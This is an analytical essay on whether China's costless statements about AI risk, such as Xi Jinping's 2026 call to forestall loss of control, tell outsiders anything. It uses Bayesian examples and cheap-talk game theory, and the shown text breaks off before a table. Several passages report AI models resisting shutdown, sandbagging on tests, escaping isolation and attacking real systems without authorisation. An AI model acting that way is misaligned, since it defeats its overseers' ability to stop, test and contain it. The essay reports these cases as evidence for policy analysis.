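# Whether costless statements on AI risk carry information: the case of China

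## What China has said about AI risk, and what it means for a statement to carry information

On 17 July 2026, Chinese president Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that "we must" keep refining measures "to forestall loss of control" of artificial intelligence. Loss of control means AI systems acting in ways that people can no longer direct or stop. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, one specialist called this Xi's first known mention of that risk for AI in particular. Other governments, and people who hope for a US-China agreement on the most advanced AI, want to know whether they can learn anything from such a sentence, since Xi gave up very little by saying it.

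Economists and political scientists call such statements cheap talk, meaning that they are costless and nonbinding, and that outsiders cannot check them directly. A costly signal, by contrast, is an act that a sender who did not mean it would find too costly to imitate. A government would send one if it stopped its own strongest company from training a new model and let foreign inspectors confirm it. The listener wants to learn the sender's type, meaning what the sender privately is or wants. Here the two types are a leadership that is seriously concerned about catastrophic AI risk and one that is not. Real leaderships vary more than this, but two types are enough to show the reasoning.

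The sentence about loss of control takes up little of the speech. In the official English text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), it comes near the end of an address mostly about growth, open-source technology and help for poorer countries. Earlier in the speech, Xi asked for laws, monitoring and emergency-response systems to "ensure that AI is always under human control". The foreign ministry's readout (the official published summary of a meeting or speech), published the same day under the title *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), includes that earlier line but omits the one about loss of control. Summaries have to leave something out, so the omission doesn't mean much, but the ministry evidently didn't think foreign readers needed the line.

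### The main statements since 2018

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that campaigns for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI, treats statements like these as evidence. Its memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) has thirteen entries quoting or describing Chinese leaders, diplomats, standards-writers and scientists, which MIRI presents as "demonstrating their desire to coordinate on the problem of AI". The memo does not discuss how much any one of them should change a reader's mind.

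The list below sorts the main statements by speaker, because a president, a ministry's advisers and a professor commit the Chinese state to different degrees. Unless a line names another text, its wording comes from MIRI, Xi's speech or *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (Sheehan 2024). Matt Sheehan studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank.

Party and state leaders:

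- October 2018: Xi, at a Politburo study session on AI: "safe/secure, reliable and controllable".
- October 2023: Xi, launching the Global AI Governance Initiative: "ensure that AI always remains under human control".
- July 2024: the Communist Party leadership, in the decision of its Third Plenum, a five-yearly policy meeting: "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence".
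- November 2024: Xi, meeting President Joe Biden: AI should not control nuclear weapons.
- January 2025: Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, in Davos: "reckless competition among countries" will produce a "gray rhino", a glaring danger that everyone ignores.
- July 2025: Premier Li Qiang, in Shanghai: a global governance framework with "broad consensus as soon as possible".
- January 2026: Xi, at a Politburo session on future industries: "guard against related risks", in the readout that the think tank CSIS translated as *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*.
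- July 2026: Xi, in Shanghai: "forestall loss of control".
- September 2026: Xi, at the White House: AI "always under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026).

Ministries and diplomats:

- September 2021: the science ministry's expert committee, in a set of ethical norms: "ensure that AI is always under human control".
- July 2023: Ambassador Zhang Jun, at the UN Security Council: AI must not become "a runaway wild horse".
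- November 2023: Vice Minister Wu Zhaohui, at the British AI Safety Summit: China signs the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems.
- July 2025: the foreign ministry, in its Global AI Governance Action Plan: "a widely recognized safety governance framework".
- September 2026: the minister of state security, in an essay: six principal risks, one of them to the security of the regime, as Rao (2026) reported in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*.

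The standards body TC260, which drafts many of China's technical AI standards under the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator:

- September 2024: Framework 1.0: "consensus and coordinated efforts on AI safety governance", in the text that a European standards office in China circulated, SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024).
- September 2025: Framework 2.0: "ensure that humans retain the final decision-making authority", as quoted by Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*.
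- September 2026: Framework 3.0: the technology's speed and direction "may exceed human anticipation and control".

Scientists and their institutions:

- 2021: Wen Gao, a laboratory director who advises the government, in a co-authored paper: without countermeasures, the result of self-improving AI "will inevitably be catastrophic".
- July 2023: Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, at the UN Security Council: a risk of AI "causing the extinction of humankind".
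- February 2025: the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of research bodies, at its launch in Paris: warning thresholds for "catastrophic or existential risks to humans", quoted in AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*
- June 2025: Andrew Yao, a winner of computing's Turing Award: sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people".

Chinese statements about AI risk get less specific as the speaker's rank rises. Zeng talks about extinction. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) recounts industry reports of models that rewrote or disabled their shutdown scripts, deliberately did worse once they detected a test, and broke out of isolation into real outside systems. Xi says "loss of control" without explaining it. An outsider therefore has to decide how much of the scientists' meaning to read into the leaders' phrases. There is some reason to read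 in a little, because the science ministry committee's norms included the line about human control two years before Xi's 2023 initiative used nearly the same words, and the committee's chair, Xue Lan, later co-authored a paper on extreme AI risks with Yao and several Western scientists.

Chinese statements are harder to interpret in translation because one word, *anquan*, means both "safety" and "security". It can refer to machines escaping human control, hacking or politically unwelcome content. Sheehan thinks that leaders who used the older phrase "safe/secure, reliable and controllable" meant national security and sovereign control over the technology. Context sometimes makes the meaning clear. In the Third Plenum decision, the clause on AI follows food, drugs and biosafety in a passage on public safety, while AI-generated content is in another section. Sheehan concludes that the leadership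 meant large-scale dangers to the public. But the official explainer published with the decision covered jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, and the safety of large models came up only in a later *People's Daily* article.

"Control" is ambiguous too. According to Sheehan and Singer, one of the party's fears is that AI could escape "human—and therefore the party's—control". A leadership worried only about its own hold on power could use much the same words as one worried about a catastrophe for everybody.

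### Information as a change in belief

A statement carries information if hearing it should change what the listener believes. Probability theory gives a rule for the size of the change, and the rule is easiest to write in odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the listener's odds before the statement, and the posterior odds are those after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability that a concerned government would make the statement divided by the probability that an unconcerned one would. If both are equally likely to make it, the ratio is 1 and the statement doesn't change the listener's odds.

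Suppose an outsider initially puts the chance that China's leaders are seriously concerned at 30%, or odds of 3 to 7. Suppose also that concerned leaders would make a statement like Xi's 90% of the time, and that unconcerned leaders would make it 80% of the time because it is well received abroad and commits them to nothing. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.8, or 1.125. Multiplying 3/7 by 1.125 gives odds of about 0.48, so the statement raises the outsider's estimate from 30% to about 33%.

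Now suppose that unconcerned leaders would make such a statement only 30% of the time, perhaps because a party that prides itself on being in charge dislikes talking about loss of control. The ratio becomes 3, the odds become 9 to 7, and belief rises to about 56%. The two calculations differ only in how often unconcerned leaders would make the statement, which outsiders cannot observe.

| | Unconcerned leaders would speak 80% of the time | Unconcerned leaders would speak 30% of the time |
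|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of the statement | 1.125 | 3 |
| Belief after the statement | about 33% | about 56% |
| Belief after silence | about 18% | about 6% |

Silence is also evidence. If unconcerned leaders would stay silent 20% of the time and concerned leaders 10%, silence halves the odds that the leaders are concerned and lowers an outsider's belief that they are from 30% to about 18%. That is a fall of twelve points, whereas the statement would have raised belief by less than three. The outsider expects to hear the statement 83% of the time, so frequent small rises offset an occasional large fall, and the average stays at 30%. Silence is more informative than a statement when nearly every leader would make that statement. Something similar is probably true of "under human control" by now. Xi has endorsed the phrase since 2023, and its absence from a major speech on AI would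 be more informative than one more appearance. "Loss of control" was newer for Xi, which is a reason to put its likelihood ratio somewhat further from 1.

The percentages here are invented, and defensible ones are hard to find. Sheehan offers a reason to keep the ratio low for the Bletchley Declaration. The declaration put no new requirements on its signatories, and Chinese officials had often worried about exclusion from international rule-making, so China had reason to sign whether or not its leaders shared the fears in the text. The 30% prior may also change from year to year. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, describe control and growth as rival aims whose balance has shifted since 2017 with the country's economic position and its view of its own technological strength.

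How much a compilation such as MIRI's should shift belief depends on how independent its statements are. Ten independent statements, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.125, would together multiply the odds by about 3.2 and raise belief from 30% to 58%. If nine of the ten only repeat an approved phrase from the first, belief rises only to 33%. MIRI's entries are somewhere in between. Zeng appears in four of them, while an ambassador's Security Council remarks and a standards committee's technical warnings look more independent. MIRI also went looking for encouraging statements, and a fair estimate would need the discouraging ones as well. It quotes Xi on keeping AI under human control but not the next sentence of the speech, in which Xi opposed "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI". It quotes TC260 on self-improving systems but not the passage a page later where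 the committee calls promoting AI innovation the first priority.

### Belief, intention and what the bureaucracy does next

So far the example has covered only what leaders believe. An outsider might also want to know what they intend, or what Chinese ministries and committees will do in the coming year. The same statement can have a different likelihood ratio for each of these questions.

A leadership can believe that AI may escape human control and still intend to build it as fast as possible, because it thinks falling behind is worse. Sheehan reports that Chinese policy advisers often cite an old party saying, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." Rao reports that when the state security minister warned about AI in September 2026, Beijing was rejecting American calls for a slowdown. Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, found that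 Chinese technology and policy circles were sceptical of a slowdown but did not reject it outright, much like their American counterparts. The minister's essay was about the dangers of AI, so it is not a sign that China plans to slow down.

Officials may act on a leader's words whatever the leader privately thinks, so a statement can help predict what the bureaucracy will do even if it doesn't reveal the leader's views. Sheehan and Singer argue that a text written for foreigners is part of China's diplomacy, whereas one written for Chinese regulators and companies is more likely to reflect real thinking and to foreshadow rules. They judge Framework 2.0 to be mainly domestic, partly because TC260 released it during China's own cybersecurity week rather than at the UN General Assembly a week later. The framework was not binding, but within ten days TC260 was inviting organisations to help draft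 a formal standard for grading AI risks. By contrast, the safety association launched in Paris seems to be aimed mainly at foreigners. Its founding document mentions existential risk, but according to AI Frontiers, in 2025 the association had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website.

Framework 3.0 came out at the opening of the same domestic event in 2026, two months after Xi's speech in Shanghai, according to the state news agency Xinhua (*《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026). In the framework, TC260 put "preventing loss of control" in the heading of one of its five governing principles. Under that heading it repeated, almost word for word, Xi's July sentence about laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Copying a president's phrases also takes little effort, and it is little evidence of whether anyone on the committee shares the worry. But it does make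 it more likely that the people who draft China's AI standards will have to write something under that heading.

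## Why statements that cost nothing may reveal nothing

In the worked example with invented percentages, the result depended on how often unworried leaders would claim to be worried about AI. Many scholars of international relations would say they do so about as often as worried leaders, because both kinds gain when a rival believes them. If so, the likelihood ratio of a sentence like Xi's is close to 1, and an outsider should learn almost nothing from it.

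### Signals, indices and the incentive to misrepresent

Robert Jervis's *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970) divides the evidence that states have about one another into signals and indices. A signal is a statement or act that gets its meaning from a shared understanding, like a diplomatic note, and a dishonest government can send it as easily as an honest one. An index is something observers think a government can't easily fake, because it is tied to what the government is or can do. Xi's sentence in Shanghai is a signal, while the electricity that a country's data centres draw is an index of how much AI it can train. A costly signal, despite its name, works more like an index. According to Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (2010), observers can believe the sources that a government can't manipulate, while the others are informative only in some contexts.

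James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asked why rivals don't tell each other the truth. War harms both sides, so some settlement should leave both better off than fighting. They may fail to reach one because each side has private information about its strength and willingness to fight, and an incentive to misrepresent it to get better terms. In a later article, quoted by Trager, Fearon wrote that "it remains unclear whether cheap talk is important in international disputes", but Trager reads his work as a whole as giving costless statements no effect.

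In Fearon's account, governments exaggerate how ready they are to fight. With AI, they are tempted to exaggerate how worried they are and how willing they are to hold back. In either case, listeners have trouble telling whether a government means what it says.

### A game with two types of government

Suppose that China's leaders are either concerned or unconcerned about AI risk, and can either declare concern or keep quiet. The United States sees which they do, then either holds back its most advanced AI work or races ahead. If it holds back, concerned Chinese leaders would do the same, while unconcerned ones would use the chance to catch up. The table gives both countries' payoffs, China's first.

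| | United States holds back | United States races |
|---|---|---|
| China's leaders are concerned | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| China's leaders are unconcerned | 4, −3 | 0, 0 |

The declaration is costless because it doesn't change any of the payoffs in the table. If American officials start from the earlier estimate of a 30% chance that China's leaders are concerned, they expect 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × (−3) = −1.2 from holding back and 0 from racing, so they race. They would hold back only if they put the chance above 50%.

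If American officials took declarations at face value, they would hold back after a declaration and race after silence. Concerned leaders would then declare, because that gets them 3 instead of 0, and so would unconcerned leaders, who would get 4 instead of 0. Since the Americans would hear the same words from both, their estimate would stay at 30%. They would do better to race even after a declaration, so taking declarations at face value can't last.

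Suppose both types of Chinese leader declare concern and the United States races whatever it hears. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, in which every type says the same thing or talks at random, and listeners rightly ignore it. The outcome can last because neither side gains by changing course alone. China's leaders get 0 whether they speak or not, and American officials have only their initial estimate to go on. When China's leaders really are concerned, both countries get 0 instead of the 3 each they could have had. Because there is a 30% chance of that case, the missing information lowers the United States' expected payoff by 0.9.

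In this game, no costless statement can change what the United States does. If one form of words made American restraint more likely than another, concerned and unconcerned leaders alike would use it. A statement might still change American beliefs slightly. If unconcerned leaders occasionally kept quiet, a declaration could raise the American estimate of the chance that China's leaders are concerned from 30% to 33%. The United States would race at either figure, so neither type of leader would have a reason to change its behaviour.

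A costly act can reveal concern where a statement can't, provided it costs insincere leaders more than sincere ones. Suppose American restraint is worth 3 to Chinese leaders who are concerned about AI risk and 4 to those who aren't, and China could secure it by letting foreign inspectors confirm that it had stopped a major training run. Doing so would cost concerned leaders 2 and unconcerned leaders 5, because the unconcerned were counting on the run to get ahead. Concerned leaders would do it for a net gain of 1, but unconcerned leaders would refuse because they would lose 1. If the act cost both groups 3.5, only unconcerned leaders would do it, because only they value American restraint at more than that.

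### What an unconcerned Beijing would gain by speaking

The game rests on the assumption that unconcerned leaders want something from the declaration. The best-documented thing they might want is standing abroad. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, used dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language articles and party documents to study the safety association launched in Paris. They concluded that the government's backing for it "likely stems primarily from aspirations for global participation". They also judged that experts in the association seemed genuinely worried about catastrophe. The scientists may therefore mean what the association says, even if their sponsors care mostly about taking part internationally.

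Developing countries are an important part of the audience for China's statements on AI risk. Two days after Xi's speech in Shanghai, the state news agency Xinhua explained it in a commentary, *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* ("Strengthen risk awareness, ensure safety and control", 2026). The commentary moves from keeping AI under human control to the shortage of computing power, data and talent in poorer countries, and presents the plans released at the conference as public goods for the world. When China warns about AI in this way, it is also offering to lead, and it would have reason to do so whether or not its leaders were worried about the risk.

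Relief from American chip controls is another plausible aim, because Chinese officials include the controls in their lists of AI risks. On 1 September 2026, Wang Lihong, an official at the Cyberspace Administration, listed five kinds of AI risk at a press conference, as the news outlet Jiemian (界面) reported in *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026). The fifth was "technological hegemony", including export controls. Anyone who accepts the whole list therefore accepts that chip controls are one of AI's dangers. Wang did not offer restraint in return for chips, so the motive is an inference from the list's contents.

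The same official accused unnamed countries of fabricating test reports to smear other countries' models. Foreign customers read those reports, and a government that wants them to buy Chinese AI has a reason to sound careful. Xi's remark in Shanghai that AI should be a "trustworthy tool" for humanity would also serve that purpose, although nothing in the speech shows that he had customers in mind.

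The game relies on the motive of slowing American laboratories, which has the weakest support. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026) comes from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank that works on technological rivalry with China. It reports that several American AI leaders called for a slowdown in September 2026, and that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a coordinated one. China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering". If Beijing professed concern mainly to slow its rival, it would have had reason to encourage these calls. Perhaps it refused because a coordinated slowdown would also bind China, or because it expected the terms to preserve an American lead. Either way, the 4 in the table may be too high.

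Both concerned and unconcerned leaders would have these motives, so none of the motives is evidence that China's leaders are unconcerned. They make both types of leader likely to speak, which pushes the likelihood ratio towards 1.

### Whose control?

Even if an outsider knew that a Chinese official was sincere, they would still have to work out what the official meant. Because *anquan* and "control" have double meanings, an honest statement about AI risk may be about the party's power over information rather than catastrophe.

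The essay that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published on 13 September 2026 shows how wide the gap can be. Chen's ministry combines foreign espionage with political security at home, and the essay came out in a magazine of the Cyberspace Administration. The financial news site Jinrongjie printed Chen's six risks, in 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026). In order, they are:

1. Political security: hostile forces use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up conflict.
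2. Cyberattack: models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos make it cheaper to find and exploit flaws in software.
3. Espionage and leaks: foreign agencies collect data with AI, and Chinese users put sensitive material into foreign products.
4. Monopoly: countries with a lead in AI restrict others' access through trade blacklists and technology controls.
5. Social governance: opaque algorithms, poisoned data and automated decisions outrun existing law.
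6. War: AI is moving from a supporting role on the battlefield to a central one.

Chen's six risks do not include loss of control. The fifth comes closest, since it includes automated decisions for which nobody is clearly responsible. Most of the others concern what people or governments do with AI. Chen wrote that the false and inflammatory material under the first heading "poses a direct threat to China's political, institutional and ideological security" (translation from China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system*, 2026). The essay opens by calling innovation "the primary driving force" and security "the baseline requirement" (translation from Cowhig's *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, 2026).

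SCSP takes the essay as the clearest evidence that the Chinese and American debates differ. Americans argue about safety against speed, and worry about what a model might do and whether it could escape oversight. In China, on this account, the main tension is between the party's control over information, data and social order and the speed at which the economy adopts AI and laboratories improve it. SCSP therefore questions whose control Xi means when he calls for human control. The state security ministry and the Cyberspace Administration lean towards control. The planning and industry ministries lean towards speed, and have a government target of raising adoption of AI agents and smart devices above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Chen's remedies fit this picture. The minister asked for stronger party leadership, tighter management of data and online information, better monitoring and more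 home-grown technology, but not slower development.

Chinese technical standards give the objection more weight, because companies have to follow them. The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, examined standards that the Cyberspace Administration released in March 2025 under the name of AI safety. Developers must test their models against a bank of at least 2,000 questions that covers 31 risks and is updated at least monthly. Violations of "core socialist values" top the list of risks. A sample question set, partly the work of a body that helped draft the standard, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. Ten of the 17 companies that signed a Chinese AI safety pledge in December 2024 contributed to the standards.

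Making a signal costly doesn't solve this problem. Monthly tests with thousands of questions cost companies money and are good evidence that the regulator is serious, but mostly about political content.

Official explanations of Xi's own words suggest something similar. Xinhua's July commentary lists biased algorithms, information bubbles and misuse of personal data as dangers. It also mentions technology getting out of control and harming human welfare, but the measures it praises are a revised cybersecurity law, rules on synthetic media and ethics standards.

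Other officials, though, use "loss of control" as an engineer would. In 界面, Wang included an emerging danger of "extreme" loss of control in the second of five risks and said it called for high vigilance. Wang's examples were AI agents that escaped their test environments during safety evaluations and attacked real outside systems. Hu Naying, who works on safety governance at a state research institute, made a more detailed argument, in which Party censorship plays no part, in October in Xinhua's *AI越界警示* ("A warning on AI overstepping its bounds", 2026). The institute had rerun such tests and found that some leading models, under certain conditions, attacked real systems without authorisation. Hu wrote that these incidents don't show that AI is generally out of control or has a mind of its own. But Hu also argued that telling an AI not to go online is no substitute for cutting the network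 connection, and that people should confirm any action involving money, important data or production equipment.

The objection is therefore strong against the minister of state security's statements and against the phrase "under human control", which could refer to censorship as well as technical safety. It is weaker when the regulator's technical staff describe a model breaking out of a test. SCSP accepts that Chinese policy covers loss of control, but thinks the people who worry about it have far less institutional power than the security and industrial bureaucracies. If that is right, an outsider can be fairly confident of what Wang and Hu mean, but should hesitate to assume that Xi means the same thing.

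### Do diplomats ignore talk?

If free statements revealed nothing, experienced officials ought to have learned to disregard them. The historical record suggests that they haven't.

Trager begins with a case from 1876, when Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied, as delicately as it could, that it could not guarantee its neutrality. The exchange was private, so German leaders had risked nothing with their own public, and they had moved no troops. The Russians believed them anyway, and from then on expected Germany to support Austria.

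Trager explains this with a three-stage model. First, one state makes a threat or lets the matter go. The other then decides whether to go ahead regardless, and whether to prepare for a conflict by arming or finding allies. Finally, each decides whether to fight. The message has no direct effect on anyone's payoffs, but it can provoke the listener into preparations that hurt the speaker even if peace holds. In 1876, the danger for Germany was that an offended Russia would turn to France. Germany would not have taken that risk if it cared little about Austria, so the Russians could treat its willingness to do so as evidence that it cared.

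This mechanism fits threats much better than warnings about AI. A threat can turn its target into an enemy, so governments that are only half-committed avoid making threats. Xi risked no comparable reaction when he told a conference in Shanghai that AI might escape control, and most foreign governments were glad to hear it. The 1876 case shows that a costless statement between rivals can be informative, but the risk of making an enemy, which made that statement informative, is largely missing here.

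Trager looked for evidence beyond single cases in a later book, *Diplomacy* (2017), which uses the Confidential Print, the papers that the British Foreign Office circulated to the cabinet and senior officials. According to ISSF, a scholarly forum that held a roundtable on the book, Trager built two related datasets from the papers for 1855 to July 1914. British officials drew about half of their inferences about other states from diplomatic exchanges, even though they had every reason to know that foreign governments lie.

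In *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, Azusa Katagiri and Eric Min (2018) compared talk with action directly. They studied the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963, when the Soviet Union pressed the Western powers to give up their position in West Berlin. They digitised more than 18,000 declassified documents. State Department files recorded what Soviet and East German officials said in private, transcripts from an American monitoring service recorded what they said in public, and White House papers recorded how determined the Americans thought the Soviets were. Katagiri and Min used statistical text analysis to turn these records into weekly measures, then estimated which kind of message changed the White House's assessment of Soviet determination.

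Material actions had the largest effect. Private statements mattered more than public ones, although the standard theory of costly signals predicts the reverse, because leaders who speak in public have more to lose by backing down. But compared with actions, both kinds of statement had only a small effect, which supports much of the sceptics' case.

Katagiri and Min also found that public statements were noisier than private ones. Governments make many public statements and address them to several audiences at once, which makes the overall message less clear. The monitoring service's files contain over 10,700 Soviet items on Berlin alone. Xi's speech in Shanghai likewise had foreign governments, developing countries, Chinese officials and investors in its audience. American negotiators may learn more from what Chinese officials say in private, for example in the AI dialogue that the two governments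 agreed to in September 2026.

Actions can mislead too. Katagiri and Min describe how the United States put its forces on worldwide alert during the 1973 Middle East war to show the Soviet Union its resolve. Many Soviet leaders were baffled and decided that President Nixon wanted to distract Americans from the Watergate scandal.

The two bodies of evidence are compatible. Trager counted the sources of officials' conclusions, while Katagiri and Min estimated how much each source changed officials' beliefs. Officials may rely on conversation regularly and still change their minds more when tanks move. Both studies measured what listeners came to believe, and neither settles whether they were right. The sceptics' claim is about what an outsider should believe, and British and American officials could have paid close attention to talk and been misled by it.

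### Always possible, but not always the only outcome

Whenever talk is costless, a babbling equilibrium exists, whatever the payoffs. If listeners ignore the speaker, the speaker has no reason to match words to facts, and if the words don't depend on the facts, listeners are right to ignore them. An outsider who treats Xi's sentence as noise is therefore making no logical mistake, and more sentences of the same kind can't prove that view wrong.

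But a game with a babbling equilibrium can also have equilibria in which talk is informative. Talk conveys nothing in the game above because both types of leader want the same response from the United States. Trager gives an everyday example in which speakers don't all want the same response. An employer is hiring a pilot for high pay and a flight steward for low pay, and can't check what applicants say about their flying experience. Their statements are still partly informative, because an applicant who lies may have to fly an aircraft and crash it.

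Changing one payoff in the game has the same effect. Suppose American restraint came with demands for inspection, and unconcerned Chinese leaders disliked the inspectors more than they valued the chance to catch up. Their payoff from American restraint might then be −1 instead of 4, and they would rather keep quiet and let the United States race. Concerned leaders would speak up, and American officials could believe them. This honest equilibrium would exist alongside the babbling one. China's dismissal of the American slowdown proposals in September is some reason to think the true payoff is well below 4.

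## How partly shared interests let free statements convey something

In the game with two types of Chinese leader, the United States could only hold back or race, but governments usually disagree by degrees. Beijing might want Washington to be somewhat more careful than Washington would choose to be, without wanting American AI work to stop. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that when two sides differ in this way, costless statements can convey a rough idea of the truth but not the exact truth, and the idea gets rougher as the two sides' wishes diverge. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects mistakes in the proof, but the theorem holds.

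### Why exact claims fail and rough ones can work

In the standard version of the model, a sender knows the state of the world, a number that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A receiver doesn't know the state and has to choose an action, which is also a number. The receiver wants the action to equal the state. The sender wants it to equal the state plus a fixed amount b, the bias, which both of them know. Each loses the square of the distance between the action and their own ideal:

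receiver's payoff = −(action − state)²

sender's payoff = −(action − state − b)²

Before the receiver acts, the sender can send a cheap-talk message.

Suppose the bias b is 0.05 and the receiver believes any number the sender reports. When the state is 0.40, the sender wants an action of 0.45 and so reports 0.45. A receiver who knows the bias will subtract 0.05. The sender then does better to report 0.50, the receiver should subtract 0.10, and the exact reports never settle. In *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026), language models playing the sender stopped at the first step. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of their reports were within 0.002 of the state plus the bias. A receiver could undo that exaggeration by subtracting the bias, so it gained the models nothing, but governments presumably anticipate such corrections.

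A sender and receiver whose interests partly align can still communicate if their statements have broad meanings rather than precise ones, as Farrell and Rabin (1996) point out in *Cheap Talk*. If the receiver recognises only a few broad messages, the smallest exaggeration available may be bigger than the sender wants, so the sender may prefer to tell the truth. Their example is a job applicant who would like to seem a little abler than she is, but not to talk herself into a job she can't do.

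With a bias of 0.05, three messages work. They could be any three words, for example "minor", "moderate" and "grave".

| Message | States in which the sender uses it | Receiver's action |
|---|---|---|
| "Minor" | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| "Moderate" | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| "Grave" | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

The receiver's best action is the midpoint of the range the message covers. When the state is 0.40 and the sender wants an action of 0.45, "moderate" leads to an action 0.15 below what the sender wants, and "grave" leads to one 0.28 above it. The sender therefore truthfully says "moderate".

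At each cut-off, the sender is indifferent between the messages on either side. When the state is 0.133, the sender wants an action of 0.183, which is 0.117 above the action that follows "minor" and 0.117 below the one that follows "moderate". When the state is 0.467, the sender wants 0.517, which is 0.217 away from both of the nearest actions, 0.300 and 0.733. The sender prefers the lower message just below a cut-off and the higher one just above it, so sending the wrong message never benefits the sender.

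The same condition fixes how many messages are possible. As Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, set out, indifference requires the cut-off plus b to lie halfway between the two neighbouring actions. It follows that each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. If there are N intervals and the shortest has length L, their lengths add up to NL + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since L has to be positive, N distinct messages are possible only if

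2N(N − 1)b < 1

With b at 0.05, the left-hand side is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so the sender can use at most three. If the bias is 0.25 or more, the sender cannot use even two, and the only equilibrium is babbling.

Although the three words are vague, they reduce the receiver's average squared error by about 81% in this example. A sender who would like to exaggerate the danger is most precise when calling it "minor" and least precise when calling it "grave". "Minor" covers 13% of the range, while "grave" covers 53%.

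### Reading Beijing with the model

In the case of AI, the state is how serious Beijing judges the danger to be, and the action is how much restraint Washington shows. The bias b is how much more restraint Beijing wants from Washington than Washington would choose with the same knowledge. The model fits only if Washington cares what Beijing really thinks. It might care because Chinese laboratories may have seen something that American ones have not, or because a worried Beijing would be more likely to restrain its own companies.

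The restraint Beijing wants from Washington also has to rise with Beijing's worry. In the earlier game it didn't, since unconcerned leaders gained even more from American restraint than concerned ones. Some Chinese writing fits that game better. CSIS's *Chinese Assessments of AI* describes an article in which two Chinese academics, Huang Rihan and Yao Haolong, argue that the United States now uses leadership in AI to maintain its hegemony. Leaders who see American AI mainly that way would want Washington to hold back however safe they thought the technology was.

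But Beijing also has reasons not to alarm Washington too much, since a badly frightened American government might demand inspections or a joint slowdown. If Beijing wants Washington to be somewhat more cautious but not to make those demands, it has reason to exaggerate only a little, and its rough statements can be credible.

The size of the bias then determines how much an outsider should learn. Suppose "seriously concerned" means a state above 0.7, so an outsider starts with the same 30% estimate as before. The table assumes that Beijing uses as many distinct messages as its bias allows and shows what an outsider should conclude from hearing the most alarming one.

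| Bias b | Most messages possible | States covered by the most alarming message | Chance that leaders are seriously concerned, after that message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.74 to 1 | 100% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.47 to 1 | 56% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 to 1 | 43% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 to 1 | 33% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0 to 1 | 30% |

The 56% and 33% in the table match the results of the first worked examples, which assumed how often unconcerned leaders would send the alarming message. Here the bias determines how often they would. With a bias of 0.05, leaders whose worry falls below 0.7 would send it a third of the time, and with a bias of 0.20 they would send it 86% of the time. Nobody has measured Beijing's bias, so the percentages are still only illustrations. But outsiders can now investigate how often unconcerned leaders would send the message by asking how much Beijing stands to gain from American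 restraint and what it would dislike about getting too much.

News can change how much a free statement conveys. Jain and Roy give the example of a regional manager who knows local conditions and wants a bigger factory than headquarters does, especially when demand looks strong. After an optimistic sales forecast, the manager gains more from exaggerating, so headquarters should trust the manager's account less. Similarly, if American models pulled further ahead, Beijing would probably gain more from American restraint. A rise in Beijing's bias from 0.05 to 0.10 would reduce the three messages to two, even if Chinese leaders' view of the danger had not changed.

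In this model, even sincere speakers are vague, because listeners wouldn't believe anything more exact. Xi's failure to explain "loss of control" therefore doesn't show that the phrase is empty. The economist Jeremy Stein applied the same reasoning to the US Federal Reserve and found that its claims about future monetary policy can be credible but not completely precise. But a government that was babbling would also sound vague to an outsider, so vagueness doesn't show whether Beijing is sincere. It would help to know whether Xi would have used milder words if Chinese leaders had been less worried.

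### Speaking to Chinese officials and foreigners at once

Beijing's statements usually have more than one audience. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, showed that a second audience can make a speaker more truthful or less so. Their model has two possible states and two audiences, each of which chooses between two actions. The speaker's payoff is the sum of what it gets from each audience. A public statement can be truthful if, in both states, the speaker gains on balance from both audiences knowing the truth.

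Suppose the leadership judges the danger of AI to be either serious or minor. Chinese officials and companies decide whether to tighten controls on AI, and foreign governments decide whether to hold back. The table gives invented values for what Beijing gains when each audience learns the truth and acts on it, rather than acting on the opposite belief.

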